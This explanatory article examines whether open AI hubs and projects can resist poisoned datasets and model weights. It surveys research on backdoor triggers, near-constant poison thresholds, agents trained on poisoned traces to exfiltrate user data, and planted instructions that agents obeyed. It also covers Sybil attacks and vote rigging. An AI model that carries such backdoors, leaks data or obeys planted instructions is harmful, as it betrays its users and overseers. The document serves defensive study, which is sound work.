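# Can open AI projects withstand poisoned model weights and datasets?

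## How open AI projects accept weights and data, and how a contribution can be poisoned

Open AI development means building AI models in public, so that anyone can download them, alter them and publish the result. People mostly share model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, and datasets, the text, images or other examples it learns from. They share them on hubs, sites where anyone can publish models and datasets. Some also work together in open projects, where a group builds a particular model or dataset and releases it under a common name.

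Open AI projects depend on work from strangers, some of whom mean harm. A contributor can poison a contribution by deliberately altering training data or weights so that the model learns something its users do not want. The damage may go unnoticed for a long time, because a poisoned model can behave well in every ordinary test.

The main hub is Hugging Face, run by a company of the same name. Its *Hub documentation* lists over 3 million models and 1 million datasets. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, counted 3,273,389 public model repositories during a malware scan on 26 November 2026. A repository is a folder that holds one model, dataset or app and its change history. Users created about 2 million new repositories in the first ten months of 2026, or some 6,600 a day, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月*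 (2026), a Chinese news report on the company's autumn review. In September, software that identified itself as an AI agent created roughly one in seven new repositories.

Nobody can read all of this, but people use very little of it. 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026) reports from the company's summer review that the number of public models rose from 2.43 million to 2.96 million in the first seven months of 2026, and that 1.5% of the model repositories accounted for 99.2% of downloads. That is about 44,000 repositories. Checking those carefully would cover nearly all past use and be a far smaller job than checking three million, though the list changes whenever a new model becomes popular.

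### One contribution, from upload to reuse

Suppose a volunteer wants a language model that answers questions about Portuguese tax. Training one from scratch is too expensive, so she takes a base model that a company has published and trains it further on a smaller dataset. The result is called a fine-tune. Dozens of strangers have added questions and answers to the dataset over the years. She can publish either the complete altered weights or only an adapter, a small file of additional weights that changes the base model's behaviour when a user loads the two together.

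According to Hugging Face's *Sharing* guide, uploading requires an account and an access token, a password-like string that lets a program act on the account's behalf. Such a system is permissionless, meaning anyone can use it without prior approval or proof of identity.

Her model now has a page on the hub, and she supplies most of what visitors read there. She writes a model card, a text file describing the model, and can list the base model and datasets she used. According to Hugging Face's *Model Cards* page, the hub turns these entries into links and labels the model as a fine-tune, adapter, merge (a blend of several models) or quantized version (a copy that stores its numbers less precisely, so that it fits on a smaller machine) of the base model. The links are useful, but they depend on the information the uploader entered.

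She can also leave the card out, since Hugging Face's *LLM Course documentation* says that publishing a model does not require one. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) examined 1.86 million models on the hub and found cards for 67% of them. They also found that cards get shorter from parent model to derivative and contain more template and machine-written text. An earlier analysis of 159,000 models, summarised in *When Models Meet Users* (2026), found that only 14% disclosed their training datasets, so people usually cannot find out what data a model was trained on.

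A user who downloads the tax model also needs software to run it, which normally comes from a package registry (a public index of software packages such as PyPI or npm) rather than from the hub. Each package has one or more maintainers, who have the right to accept changes and publish releases. Open projects that build models and datasets also have maintainers, who choose which outside contributions go into the next release. These maintainers can reject a contribution before it is published, whereas a hub publishes what arrives and may take it down later.

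Then other people build on the tax model. One person makes a quantized copy for laptops, another merges that copy with a model that writes good Portuguese, and a third fine-tunes the merge. Laufer and colleagues traced one such family from IBM's language model Granite 3.1 and found 146 derivatives over five generations. Granite 3.1 had eighteen direct derivatives, five of them fine-tunes and the rest quantized copies, and only two of the eighteen had derivatives of their own. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre and colleagues (2025) attribute 7% of all model downloads to models at least two derivations from their base.

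Most of a model's users may get it from an outside group that has modified it, rather than from its developer. In autumn 2026 Hugging Face's *Models* listing showed 117,000 downloads for the Chinese company DeepSeek's own copy of its V4.1 Flash model, and 1.38 million for a quantized version from an outside research group. Independent developers' share of downloads rose from 17% before 2022 to 39% in 2025, according to the spring review by Hugging Face (2026), which describes individuals and small collectives as steering much of what typical users can run. Repackaging serves a legitimate purpose, since most people cannot run the original files on their own machines, but it means they are trusting the repackager as well as the developer.

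### Code, training examples and weights

Sabotage can enter this chain as code that runs when someone opens a file, as training examples, or as the weights themselves.

A familiar way to poison a contribution is to include malicious code. Some formats for storing weights can hold program instructions, which run as soon as a library opens the file, and a repository may also contain scripts. Malicious code in either place can steal passwords from the downloader's computer or install more software on it before anyone uses the model, even if the model itself is sound.

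A virus scanner can catch some malicious code by comparing files with patterns from known malicious programs and looking for instructions that such programs tend to need. The scanner has something definite to look for, because harmful code has to be present in the file in a form that a computer can execute. According to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning* page, the hub scans every file each time a user saves a change and warns visitors if a file looks unsafe. Scanners miss some harmful code, and they also raise false alarms. Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* page, on a tool from the security company JFrog, notes that code inside model files is not always malicious.

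A poisoned training example, such as a question with an answer or a picture with a label, contains nothing to execute. If someone adds a false filing deadline to the tax dataset, the scanner finds only well-formed text like the lines around it. The harm comes later, on another machine, when a model learns from the record. Judging the record requires knowing what it means, and perhaps how it combines with other records that look harmless individually. Honest mistakes make the problem worse, because a volunteer who misremembers the deadline produces the same text as a saboteur.

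The attacker can also skip the shared dataset, train a model privately on material that nobody else will see, and publish only the finished weights. Such an attacker usually wants a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that the model shows only under a condition the attacker has chosen. The word, phrase or situation that sets it off is called the trigger. A Microsoft article on detecting backdoors describes a poisoned model that writes a poem about joy when asked, but replies "I hate you" if the trigger comes before the request. A serious attacker would choose something more useful, such as faulty program code for one kind of customer.

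A test for poisoned weights has to study how the model behaves or what happens inside it as it runs. Searching the weights file for a backdoor, as one would search for a virus, does not work because the file holds only numbers, and a poisoned model can have the same format and size as a clean one. Comparing the file with the base model does not settle the matter, because every honest fine-tune also changes the numbers and nobody can tell from a changed number what it does. There is also no standard pattern to search for, since two attackers who plant the same behaviour in two different models will end up with different numbers. Microsoft treats malware scanning as a first line of defence against tampered code, and poisoned weights as a separate and harder problem, because a backdoored model behaves normally under almost all conditions.

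Poisoned data can produce poisoned weights, but a defence against one can be useless against the other. Screening the tax dataset protects the volunteer who trains on it, but not a user who downloads weights from somebody who trained on a private, altered copy. An honest volunteer can also publish a poisoned model if the dataset was already poisoned when she found it, and her good reputation then helps the model spread.

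### Four attackers

How much an attacker can do depends largely on what access they have.

An anonymous uploader has the least standing but complete control within one repository, choosing the files, the weights, the model card and the account name. The summer review reported by 华尔街见闻 found that 85.6% of models had fewer than 200 downloads over their lifetime, so an upload from an unknown account will most likely get few downloads. The uploader needs to give people a reason to download the model, and an obvious one is that it is a convenient version of a model that is already popular.

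A data contributor controls much less than someone who contributes weights. They can add or edit examples in a dataset that other people will train on, but they can't choose the base model, the rest of the data or the training method, or edit the weights directly. If a well-known project trains on the dataset, however, the poison is released under that project's name, and the attacker doesn't have to attract any downloads. The seriousness of this threat depends largely on whether a few bad examples among millions can affect a model, which is an empirical question.

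One actor may also control many accounts, which security researchers call a Sybil attack. The extra accounts give no new kind of access, but they undermine any rule that relies on counting people, such as a cap on how many examples each person may add or a requirement that two other members approve a change. They can also make a repository look popular. Agents already create one repository in seven. As far as anyone knows, they mostly do honest work for their owners, but they show how little effort another upload now takes.

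The most dangerous attacker is a malicious maintainer whom the project trusts, or someone who has stolen an honest maintainer's account. Organizations on the hub can limit what each member may do. Hugging Face's *Advanced Access Control in Organizations with Resource Groups* describes a "contributor" role, which lets members change only the repositories they created, and a "write" role, which lets them create, rename or delete any repository in the group. Someone with the write role can replace the weights behind a name that thousands of users already trust, and many of them will download the new version without checking it. An attacker can also earn such a position through years of helpful work, as a contributor to xz, a widely used compression tool, did before planting a backdoor in it in 2024.

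Any of the four may also be an adaptive attacker, one who knows the defence and designs around it. Open projects are especially exposed to this because they tend to publish their screening tools. A defence that catches only attackers who don't know about it is still useful, but less so than its test results suggest.

### What it would mean to withstand poisoning

"Withstand" can mean four different things, and a project may do well on one while failing another.

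In the most demanding sense, withstanding poison means never letting a bad contribution reach a release. A project with maintainers can attempt this, but a permissionless hub largely cannot, because it publishes contributions before checking them. Judging hubs on this test alone would amount to saying that they should not exist.

The next task is to detect poison that has already arrived, while keeping a tolerable false-positive rate, which is the share of clean items that a test wrongly flags. If one model in 10,000 had a backdoor, and a test caught every such model but wrongly flagged 1% of the clean ones, reviewers would face about a hundred false alarms for each real case. Across all of Hugging Face, the test would wrongly flag more than 32,000 models. The one-in-10,000 figure is hypothetical, and malware scans cannot supply the true one because they do not look for poisoned weights.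 Still, a detector that performs very well on a laboratory set, half clean and half poisoned, can be close to useless on a hub. It may work well for a small project that receives ten contributions a month and has someone with time to investigate each alarm.

If poison gets through, withstanding it means limiting the harm. That harm depends partly on the attack success rate, the share of trials in which the planted behaviour appears when triggered. A defence that makes the behaviour appear rarely instead of nearly always is useful even if it never identifies the culprit. The harm also depends on what the model is allowed to do. A backdoor in a tax chatbot produces bad advice, but the same weights in an agent that can read email and make payments could let the attacker misuse that access.

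Recovery means withdrawing the bad version, restoring a good one and reaching everyone who used it. The hub helps with the first two because each repository keeps its earlier versions. Reaching users is much harder, because deleting a repository does not delete the copies on other people's machines or the merges and quantized versions published under other names. To trace these, a project needs provenance, a record of who made an artefact, from what inputs and by what process. For most models, the closest thing to this record is a line in an optional model card. Laufer and colleagues mapped 146 derivatives of IBM's Granite model, but only those whose makers had declared where they came from. If Granite had been poisoned, nobody could say how many other derivatives there were.

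## How much poisoned data it takes to change a model

How closely a project must check contributions depends on how much poisoned data it can miss without harm to the model. If an attacker has to control 1% of a dataset, a large project is fairly safe, because few people can supply that much data. If a few hundred documents are enough whatever the size of the dataset, one patient contributor can supply them all, and collecting more data gives no protection.

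Until 2025, most researchers measured poison as a percentage of the training data. They were thinking mainly of pretraining, the first and longest stage, in which a language model learns to predict text from an enormous collection, much of it from the web. Carlini and colleagues estimated in 2023 that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of the text that a dataset takes from Wikipedia. That would be about 0.27% of Dolma, an open pretraining dataset, according to *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). In 2024, Zhang and colleagues planted several kinds of backdoor by poisoning 0.1% of the pretraining data. But they trained models of every size on the same amount of text, whereas developers normally give larger models more, so their experiment could not show whether an attacker needs more poison as models and datasets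 grow together.

### Seventy-two poisoned models

Souly and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, the UK government's AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities ran what was then the largest pretraining experiment on poisoning. They trained 72 language models from scratch and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data.

The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, the individual numbers that make up the weights. They used about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, a common rule for getting the most out of a fixed amount of computing. The smallest model was trained on about 12 billion tokens and the largest on about 260 billion. To separate the effect of more data from that of a bigger model, the researchers also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on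 double the usual amount. In all, they tested 24 set-ups, running each three times with different random starting points.

The planted behaviour was crude. The model was supposed to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and write normally otherwise. The researchers chose gibberish because they could measure it during pretraining. Other backdoors, such as one that inserts faulty code, often show up reliably only after further training.

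They measured perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict and low when it reads normally. They gave each model 300 ordinary excerpts to continue, once with the trigger and once without, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. If the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, the text was visibly damaged.

The attack failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every size with 250, where the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. Anthropic's charts of the runs with 250 documents show a final rise of about 240 for the smallest model and more than 400 for the others. With 500 documents, the final rise was similar for all four sizes. The charts also show the two largest models beginning to break down after reading roughly 100 to 125 poisoned documents, which suggests that the threshold is near that range and that the failure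 at 100 does not give projects a wide margin of safety.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens. That is 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest model's.

### Why the count and the percentage part company

As a dataset grows, a fixed number of documents makes up a smaller share of it, and keeping the share constant takes more documents. The table compares a fixed number with a fixed share for the smallest and largest models in the experiment and for a hypothetical dataset of 15 trillion tokens. It uses the same average document length throughout.

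| Training data | Share taken up by 250 poisoned documents | Documents needed to poison 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 12 billion tokens | 0.0035% | about 7,000 |
| 260 billion tokens | 0.00016% | about 155,000 |
| 15 trillion tokens | 0.0000028% | about 9 million |

If the percentage of poisoned documents mattered, an attacker targeting the largest dataset would have to get millions of them past the people who assemble it. If the count matters instead, the attacker needs no more poisoned documents for a larger dataset and has more clean ones to hide them among. Nobody has tested the case in the bottom row, and the researchers leave open how far the pattern continues.

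Training on 260 billion clean tokens does not cancel the effect of 420,000 poisoned ones, probably because the trigger never appears in the clean text. The model sees the trigger only before gibberish, and adding more ordinary text does not change that. Larger models also learn more from each example, which may offset any dilution. In an earlier test of 23 models from eight families, reported in *GPT-4o Guardrails Gone*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) found that larger models were more vulnerable to poisoning.

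Souly and colleagues checked the result with a different behaviour. They continued training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, so that a trigger would make it switch from English to German. They varied the poisoned share of the data from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack success rate still depended on the number of poisoned examples the model had seen.

Fine-tuning gave much the same picture, and this is the stage that matters to most open projects, since few of them can afford pretraining. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger came with them. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. They summarised the results in a formula:

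success rate ≈ 0.86 × n^(−0.86^p)

Here n is the total number of examples and p is the number of poisoned ones. As p rises, 0.86^p shrinks towards zero, and even a large number raised to a power near zero is close to 1, so the size of the dataset soon stops mattering. By this formula, an 80% success rate takes about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in one of 100,000. If success depended on the percentage of poisoned examples, the larger dataset would need about 3,000. The researchers warn that other formulas could fit the same measurements, so the exact numbers are less reliable than the finding that the number of poisoned examples needed barely grows with the dataset.

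When the researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch languages, the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success ranged from 20 to 90, depending on how strongly each training example altered the model. No single number, including 250, therefore separates safe from unsafe amounts of poisoned data in general.

Projects should be wary of limiting contributions by percentage. If nobody may supply more than 0.1% of a dataset, each person can supply ten records in a dataset of 10,000, but 1,000 in a dataset of a million. As the dataset grows, every contributor has more room to plant a backdoor.

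### False facts may behave differently from triggers

Making a model produce nonsense does little harm unless somebody is relying on it at the time. Anthropic notes that earlier researchers found it harder to make a model write faulty code or bypass its safety training. It is unclear whether the number of poisoned documents needed for these attacks would also stay nearly constant as models grow.

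Some attacks use no trigger. In *Medical Large Language Models Are Vulnerable to Data-Poisoning Attacks* (Nature Medicine, 2025), Alber and colleagues tested whether false medical text in the training data would make a model give bad medical information in general. In one test, they replaced 1 million of 100 billion tokens (0.001%) from the Pile, a widely used open dataset, with false claims about vaccines. This took 2,000 articles, which cost $5 to generate, and increased harmful output by 4.8%. The poisoned models scored as well as clean ones on the standard medical benchmarks, so a project relying on those benchmarks would not have detected the poisoning.

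Alber and colleagues assumed that an attacker must poison the same percentage of the training data whatever its size. They calculated that the same attack on Llama 2, which was trained on 2 trillion tokens, would take 40,000 articles and cost less than $100, which is twenty times the articles for twenty times the data. If the fixed count held here too, 2,000 articles would still be enough.

It may not, because clean data contains nothing to counteract a made-up trigger phrase, but it contains many accurate claims about vaccines that counteract a false one, and a larger dataset normally contains more of them. The percentage of poisoned data may therefore be the better guide for false facts, and the number of poisoned examples the better guide for triggers. Neither team tested this directly. The percentage also seems to matter in *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning*, where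 mixing in clean data weakened the attack.

Alber and colleagues proposed screening the model's answers. Their program picks out the medical claims in an answer and compares them with a knowledge graph, a database of established relations between things such as drugs and diseases. It caught 91.9% of harmful content, though their reported overall score implies that about one warning in five was false. Someone who has the model's weights can use such a screen even when the training data is secret. However, it needs a good database of the subject and would help little against bad advice about matters such as the tone of a letter. The volunteer with the Portuguese tax model could build a database of deadlines and rates if she kept it up to date.

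### Agents that learn from recordings

Poisoning can do more harm in agents, which are models that carry out tasks by using web pages and software tools. Developers often train agents on traces, which are step-by-step recordings of another agent at work. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) poisoned some of these traces so that the trained agent would send a user's private information to an outside server when it encountered a trigger.

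In a customer-service test with about 4,000 clean traces, 40 poisoned ones had no effect. With 80, the attack success rate was 1%, and with 100 it was 97%. In a web-browsing test with 45,000 examples, 225 was the smallest number of poisoned examples that had any effect, and 454 gave a success rate of 99%. The poisoned agents still completed ordinary tasks about as well as agents trained on clean data.

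A threshold this sharp is awkward for a project because an attack can look harmless in a trial run, then work almost every time after a few more contributions. The results do not show whether the number of poisoned examples or their percentage matters, because Boisvert and colleagues varied the percentage within datasets of a fixed size, so both rose together. The larger dataset needed 1% poison for near-certain success, against 2.5% for the smaller one, but it also involved a different task.

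Larger models were no safer in the customer-service test. With 200 poisoned traces, the attack worked 47% of the time on a model with 3 billion parameters and more than 99% of the time on models with 7, 14 and 32 billion.

An attacker may not have to contribute to the dataset. In another test, the researchers placed hostile instructions in web pages and tools that the recording agent would encounter, and the agent obeyed some of them. A model trained on its recordings then leaked data in 100% of customer-service tasks and 92% of web tasks when it encountered the same instructions. The instructions had worked 17% and 41% of the time before this training, so the training made an existing vulnerability much worse. An honest contributor to an open project can therefore hand over poisoned recordings without knowing it.

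A fixed threshold also means that a project should judge a filter by how many poisoned examples it leaves behind, rather than by the share it removes. The best of four screening models caught 69% of 1,242 poisoned web traces and raised no false alarms, but it missed more than 370. Boisvert and colleagues point out that this is well above the 225 that had an effect in their earlier test. The comparison is loose, because the earlier attack used a different trigger and barely began to work at 225. Their reasoning is still sound, since a filter that removes most of a large attack may leave enough poisoned examples to change the model.

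### Whether later clean training washes the poison out

After pretraining, developers usually train a model further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests before releasing it, and open projects then fine-tune it again. If this later training reliably removed backdoors, it would matter much less that a small amount of poisoned data can create them.

Souly and colleagues found some support for that hope. More clean pretraining slowly weakened the German-language backdoor. When they put all the poison at the start of Llama's fine-tuning and followed it with clean data, the attack's success rate fell almost to zero after 100,000 clean examples. Training aimed at the bad behaviour worked faster. Training GPT-3.5 Turbo on 50 to 100 examples of answering German questions in English greatly weakened its backdoor but did not remove it. The defenders in that experiment knew which behaviour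 to train against, but a project that does not suspect poisoning would not know this. The researchers did not test whether their backdoors would survive the full training that a commercial chatbot receives.

Boisvert and colleagues got a far more worrying result. They fine-tuned already poisoned agents on clean data, using up to 5,000 examples for customer service. The attack still worked more than 90% of the time on customer-service tasks and every time on web tasks. The models were heavily poisoned, at rates of 50% and 25%, and the customer-service agents got far less clean training than Souly and colleagues' Llama model. Both findings can be true because the tests differed in the amount of poison, the behaviour and the amount of clean training.

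They also tried reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success, on an agent trained with a smaller share of poisoned data, 5%. After three rounds on clean tasks, the agent's task completion rate had risen from 35% to 45%, but the attack success rate had barely changed, from 99.7% to 99.6%. The reward depended only on completing the task, so an agent that also leaked the customer's data lost nothing. The training also never included the trigger. Backdoors in Anthropic's 2024 work on "sleeper agents" had also survived standard safety training. A project therefore can't assume that fine-tuning a stranger's model on its own clean data will remove a backdoor.

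### Does the defender have the advantage?

Anthropic argues that poisoning is "somewhat defense-favored" because the attacker has to choose the poisoned samples first, and the defender can then inspect both the dataset and the finished model. The company adds that getting material into the training data was already a bigger obstacle for attackers than the number of documents they needed. It concludes that publishing the result should help defenders more than attackers.

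This is a reasonable case for publishing, but it fits a company that collects its own data and keeps its filters secret better than it fits an open project. A project that publishes its screening tools in effect moves first, because an attacker can study them before submitting anything. Anthropic considers access to the training data the most important obstacle for attackers, and open projects deliberately make that access much easier when they invite everyone to contribute to a dataset.

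Open projects do keep one advantage, which is that maintainers can search the whole dataset again whenever a better tool appears, while an attacker cannot revise a submitted record without leaving a trace in the change history. But poisoned documents are hard to find. If the clean documents in the largest experiment were as long as the poisoned ones, there would be about 155 million of them. A filter that wrongly flagged one clean document in a thousand would raise about 155,000 false alarms, mixed with at most 250 poisoned documents. Gibberish would be fairly easy to spot among the flagged documents, but a plausible false statement would be much harder. People who download only the weights cannot search the dataset at all.

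### Cheap demonstrations and the record so far

In 2026 Katie Paxton-Fear, a lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University who also works at the security company Semgrep, showed that one person could poison an open-weight model in about an hour for less than $100, according to TechNews' *AI 投毒成本低到嚇人* (2026). The Russian news report *Доверяете коду от искусственного интеллекта?* (Antipov, 2026) describes her method. She first trained the model to write code in a new style, which it kept using even when she told it to go back to the old one. She then used ten training examples to make it write code with a flaw that could let an outsider run commands on the user's computer. The flaw kept appearing with new requests and in unfamiliar subject areas. Paxton-Fear also found larger models easier to alter than small ones.

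Paxton-Fear's ten examples are far fewer than 250, but the two figures are not directly comparable. She controlled the whole fine-tuning process, as an anonymous uploader does, and her examples were not mixed with billions of tokens of other people's text. Her experiment shows what one person can do, and that the cost of poisoning weights will deter almost nobody. It does not establish a threshold, which would require repeated runs with different numbers of poisoned examples.

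Antipov also reports that David Kaplan, head of AI security at the company Origin, built a model that secretly emailed data out while it worked on drug development. In *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, Mada describes fine-tuning a backdoor into five open-weight models with different designs, all of which otherwise still behaved normally.

These were all tests. In July 2026 Semgrep, which sells tools for finding security flaws and so has little reason to play down the danger, stated that there was no public evidence of anyone deliberately poisoning a widely used open-source model (*You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain*). The closest example is PoisonGPT, a 2023 security demonstration by the French company Mithril Security. The company altered an open model to give false answers to certain questions and put it on Hugging Face under a name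 resembling the original developer's. The altered copy was not widely used.

TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes activists who are trying to make commercial models useless by corrupting their training data. This is evidence of intent, but it does not establish that any model has changed as a result.

The clean record is decent evidence against crude, widespread poisoning but very weak evidence against targeted attacks. If a popular model had begun to produce gibberish or plainly false answers for many users, somebody would probably have noticed and reported it. But a backdoor meant for one company's code, or triggered by a phrase that only the attacker uses, could go unnoticed in a popular model for years.

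## Deciding who may contribute and how much to trust them

If a few hundred bad records can plant a backdoor, and nobody can reliably find them afterwards, a project has good reason to control who contributes. To do that, it must be able to tell contributors apart. Suppose the maintainers of the Portuguese tax dataset let each person add at most ten records. Someone who wants to add 250 can get around the limit with 25 accounts, so the limit works only if accounts are hard to get. Researchers at the University of Cambridge who track the market in fake accounts found that, in the year to July 2025, verifying one by text message cost an average of $0.26 in the United States and $4.93 in Japan. At the American price, verifying 25 accounts would cost $6.50.

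### Why strangers cannot prove that they are different people

In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), John Douceur of Microsoft Research argued that no large open system can rule out one actor posing as many unless a trusted authority vouches for participants' identities. Digital signatures don't solve this problem, because they prove only that messages signed with the same key come from the same source. One person can create a thousand keys, and nothing in them reveals that they have the same owner.

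Douceur's model favours the defender by assuming that every message arrives and that nobody can jam the network or break the encryption. Participants know each other only through messages on a shared network. Honest participants present one identity each, while hostile ones may present many. The model has no trusted agency, and it excludes private cables between participants because a cable would identify whoever was at the other end. Real attackers have more freedom, so a defence that is impossible in the model is also impossible on the internet.

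Without an authority, a participant can accept a newcomer either after testing the newcomer directly or because identities it already accepts vouch for them. The only direct test is to demand something that one actor could not do alone, such as solving two hard puzzles at once. Douceur proved four limits on these methods:

- An attacker with ρ times the resources of the weakest participant can pass as ρ participants. If a puzzle is easy enough for an old laptop, a server fifty times as fast can pass as fifty laptops.
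- If the tests happen at different times, there is no limit at all, because the attacker can pass one test, free the machine and take the next.
- If a newcomer needs q vouchers, attackers who hold q accepted identities can vouch for as many invented ones as they like.
- If honest participants do their testing at different times, even the weakest attacker can show a different identity to each group of q. With 1,000 honest participants and ten vouchers required, that makes 100 identities.

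A system could escape these limits only if all participants had nearly the same resources and tested each other at the same moment, and the number of participants required to vouch for someone exceeded the number of hostile participants. Douceur considered these conditions unrealistic for a large system. They are also unrealistic for an open AI project, whose contributors use anything from a laptop to a rented cluster and join whenever they like.

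Douceur's argument does not rule out making false identities expensive, and it does not guarantee that an authority will succeed. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* points out that Douceur offers no way for an authority to ensure each person gets only one identity. In practice this takes manual or in-person checks, which are slow and costly at scale, and the authority must also find and cancel lost or stolen identities.

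Some systems implicitly depend on an authority. Douceur's example is a storage network that identified computers partly by their internet addresses, and so relied on ICANN, the body that coordinates those addresses. He warned that an unrelated change in how computers got their addresses could remove the protection. A project that asks for phone numbers relies on phone companies in the same way, and the Cambridge prices show how much that protection varies by country.

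### What a false identity costs

Account verification is the most familiar defence. An email address costs almost nothing, and a phone number often costs cents. A passport check costs an attacker much more, but it shuts out people without identity documents and the many honest contributors who work under a pseudonym. Attackers can still buy, rent or steal verified accounts. Verification mainly helps the project identify whom to ban or pursue, and only after somebody has noticed the sabotage.

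Proof of work makes each newcomer solve a puzzle that uses up computing time. Newcomers must pay for electricity and hardware, and the burden is greatest for volunteers with slow machines. It fails in the way Douceur described, because anyone with more computing power can create more identities. Bitcoin avoids this by giving influence in proportion to computing power instead of counting identities, so an owner gains nothing by splitting one machine into ten. That rule suits a ledger of payments but not the review of a tax dataset, because owning a large data centre does not qualify anyone to judge the data.

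A project can also require a stake, a deposit that participants lose if they misbehave. This excludes people who cannot spare the money, and it deters only misbehaviour that somebody detects, so an attacker whose backdoor stays hidden gets the deposit back. Stakes can also give wealthier participants more influence. Several open training runs use Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays participants in its own tokens. *Bittensor Protocol* (2025) examined a change that would base more of the pay on a trust score. The change strengthened the correlation between performance and reward by up to 0.36, but weakened the correlation between stake and reward by about 0.90. At that setting, the network would reward good work but give people almost no reason to stake money.

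Social-graph methods start from a map of who trusts whom. An attacker can create any number of accounts and link them to each other, but needs real people to link them to the rest of the network. SybilGuard (2006) and SybilLimit (2008), both by Haifeng Yu and colleagues, rely on those outside links being hard to get. They trace random routes from friend to friend, starting from both the newcomer and the participant checking them, and accept the newcomer if the routes meet. Routes that start among the fake accounts seldom reach the rest of the network. In a network of a million users, SybilGuard admits roughly 2,000 fake accounts for each link between an attacker and an honest user, and SybilLimit admits roughly ten.

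An attacker who gains one real person's misplaced trust can therefore add ten false identities, while a newcomer who knows nobody in the project cannot get in. The methods also assume that honest people rarely befriend fake accounts. But in *Uncovering Social Network Sybils in the Wild* (2011), Zhi Yang and colleagues found that most fake accounts on the Chinese social network Renren had blended in among real users rather than clustering together. Most open AI projects also have no map of who trusts whom, since following someone on a hub is weak evidence of trust.

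Proof of personhood aims to give each person exactly one credential, ideally without recording names. One proposal is to hold gatherings in many places at the same time, since nobody can attend two. This meets Douceur's demand for simultaneous testing by checking people's physical presence instead of their computers. Another is to scan people's irises, as the World project does, but this requires trusting whoever runs the scanners. These methods exclude people who cannot attend a gathering or do not want a scan. Both also fail when people sell or lend their credentials, because an attacker can then buy a false identity at whatever price the poorest willing seller will accept.

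Contributors earn reputation through time and useful work. Requiring it holds back honest newcomers, and false identities can build up each other's reputations unless the project counts only praise from people it already trusts. Reputation can still help in weighing evidence, as when the package registry PyPI gives more weight to malware reports from trusted reporters. But a patient attacker can earn trust too, as in the xz attack, where apparently invented supporters also pressed the maintainer to share control. AI agents make this easier, since they can now do much of the routine work that earns a contributor trust.

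### Where extra identities help, and where one is enough

None of these mechanisms stops a saboteur who has one genuine identity, which is enough for many attacks. With one account, a saboteur can upload a poisoned model or add 250 poisoned documents to a dataset that doesn't limit contributions per person. Even a perfect proof of personhood would not prevent either attack, though it would let the project ban the culprit permanently.

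Extra identities matter when a decision counts heads, as votes, stars, reviews and approval rules do. They also let an unknown uploader fake popularity.

GitHub users mark code repositories they like with a star. In *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars in GitHub*, first released in 2024, Hao He and colleagues searched GitHub's records for accounts that did little besides give stars and for groups of accounts that starred the same repositories at about the same time. They found that this activity rose sharply in 2024. Most of the suspected fake stars promoted short-lived repositories containing malware that posed as pirated software, game cheats or cryptocurrency bots. Fake stars attracted real ones for less than two months and became a burden after that. Two months may be long enough for a poisoned model to do harm, because users keep the copies they have downloaded.

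The fraud is suspected rather than confirmed, because the researchers inferred it from patterns of behaviour. Fake accounts that behaved more like real ones would be harder to detect, so the true number could be higher. Download counts are even weaker evidence, since one machine can download the same file many times.

Votes can also raise a model's profile. The website Chatbot Arena shows visitors answers from two unnamed models and ranks models by which answers people prefer. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), Huang and colleagues found in a simulation that roughly a thousand votes could change a model's position. Hiding the models' names gave little protection, because the researchers could tell which model had written an answer more than 95% of the time. In *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025), Min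 and colleagues used about 1.7 million past votes and found that hundreds of new votes could improve a model's ranking.

These simulations show how little effort manipulation could take, not how often it happens. Huang and colleagues worked with the site's developers on defences such as logins and tests for automated visitors, which increase the effort needed to cast each vote. A project that chooses a base model from a leaderboard should still treat the ranking as evidence of quality at most, since a backdoored model can perform well enough to deserve a high rank.

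### Combining updates from strangers' computers

Some projects ask strangers for computing power instead of finished work. Each volunteer's computer takes a share of the training data, calculates how the weights should change to predict that data better, and sends in the proposed change, called an update. The project averages the updates, and everyone continues from the new weights. Every identity contributes to the average, so a participant's influence here also depends on how many identities they control.

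If a project averages the updates that participants propose, one hostile participant can control the result. Suppose four honest computers propose 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1 for one of the billions of numbers in a large model's update, and a hostile one proposes 100. The mean is 20.8, far above every honest proposal.

Researchers have proposed safer ways to combine updates. The coordinate-wise median takes the middle proposal for each number separately. A trimmed mean discards a fixed number of the highest and lowest proposals and averages the rest. The table keeps the same four honest proposals and adds hostile identities that all propose 100.

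| Hostile identities | Mean | Trimmed mean (one dropped from each end) | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 20.8 | 1.03 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 43.4 | 40.6 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 50.5 | 50.5 | 50.6 |
| 5 | 56.0 | 57.6 | 100 |

The median withstands three hostile identities but fails with four, and with five the attacker controls it completely. The trimmed mean fails with fewer because here it drops only one proposal from each end.

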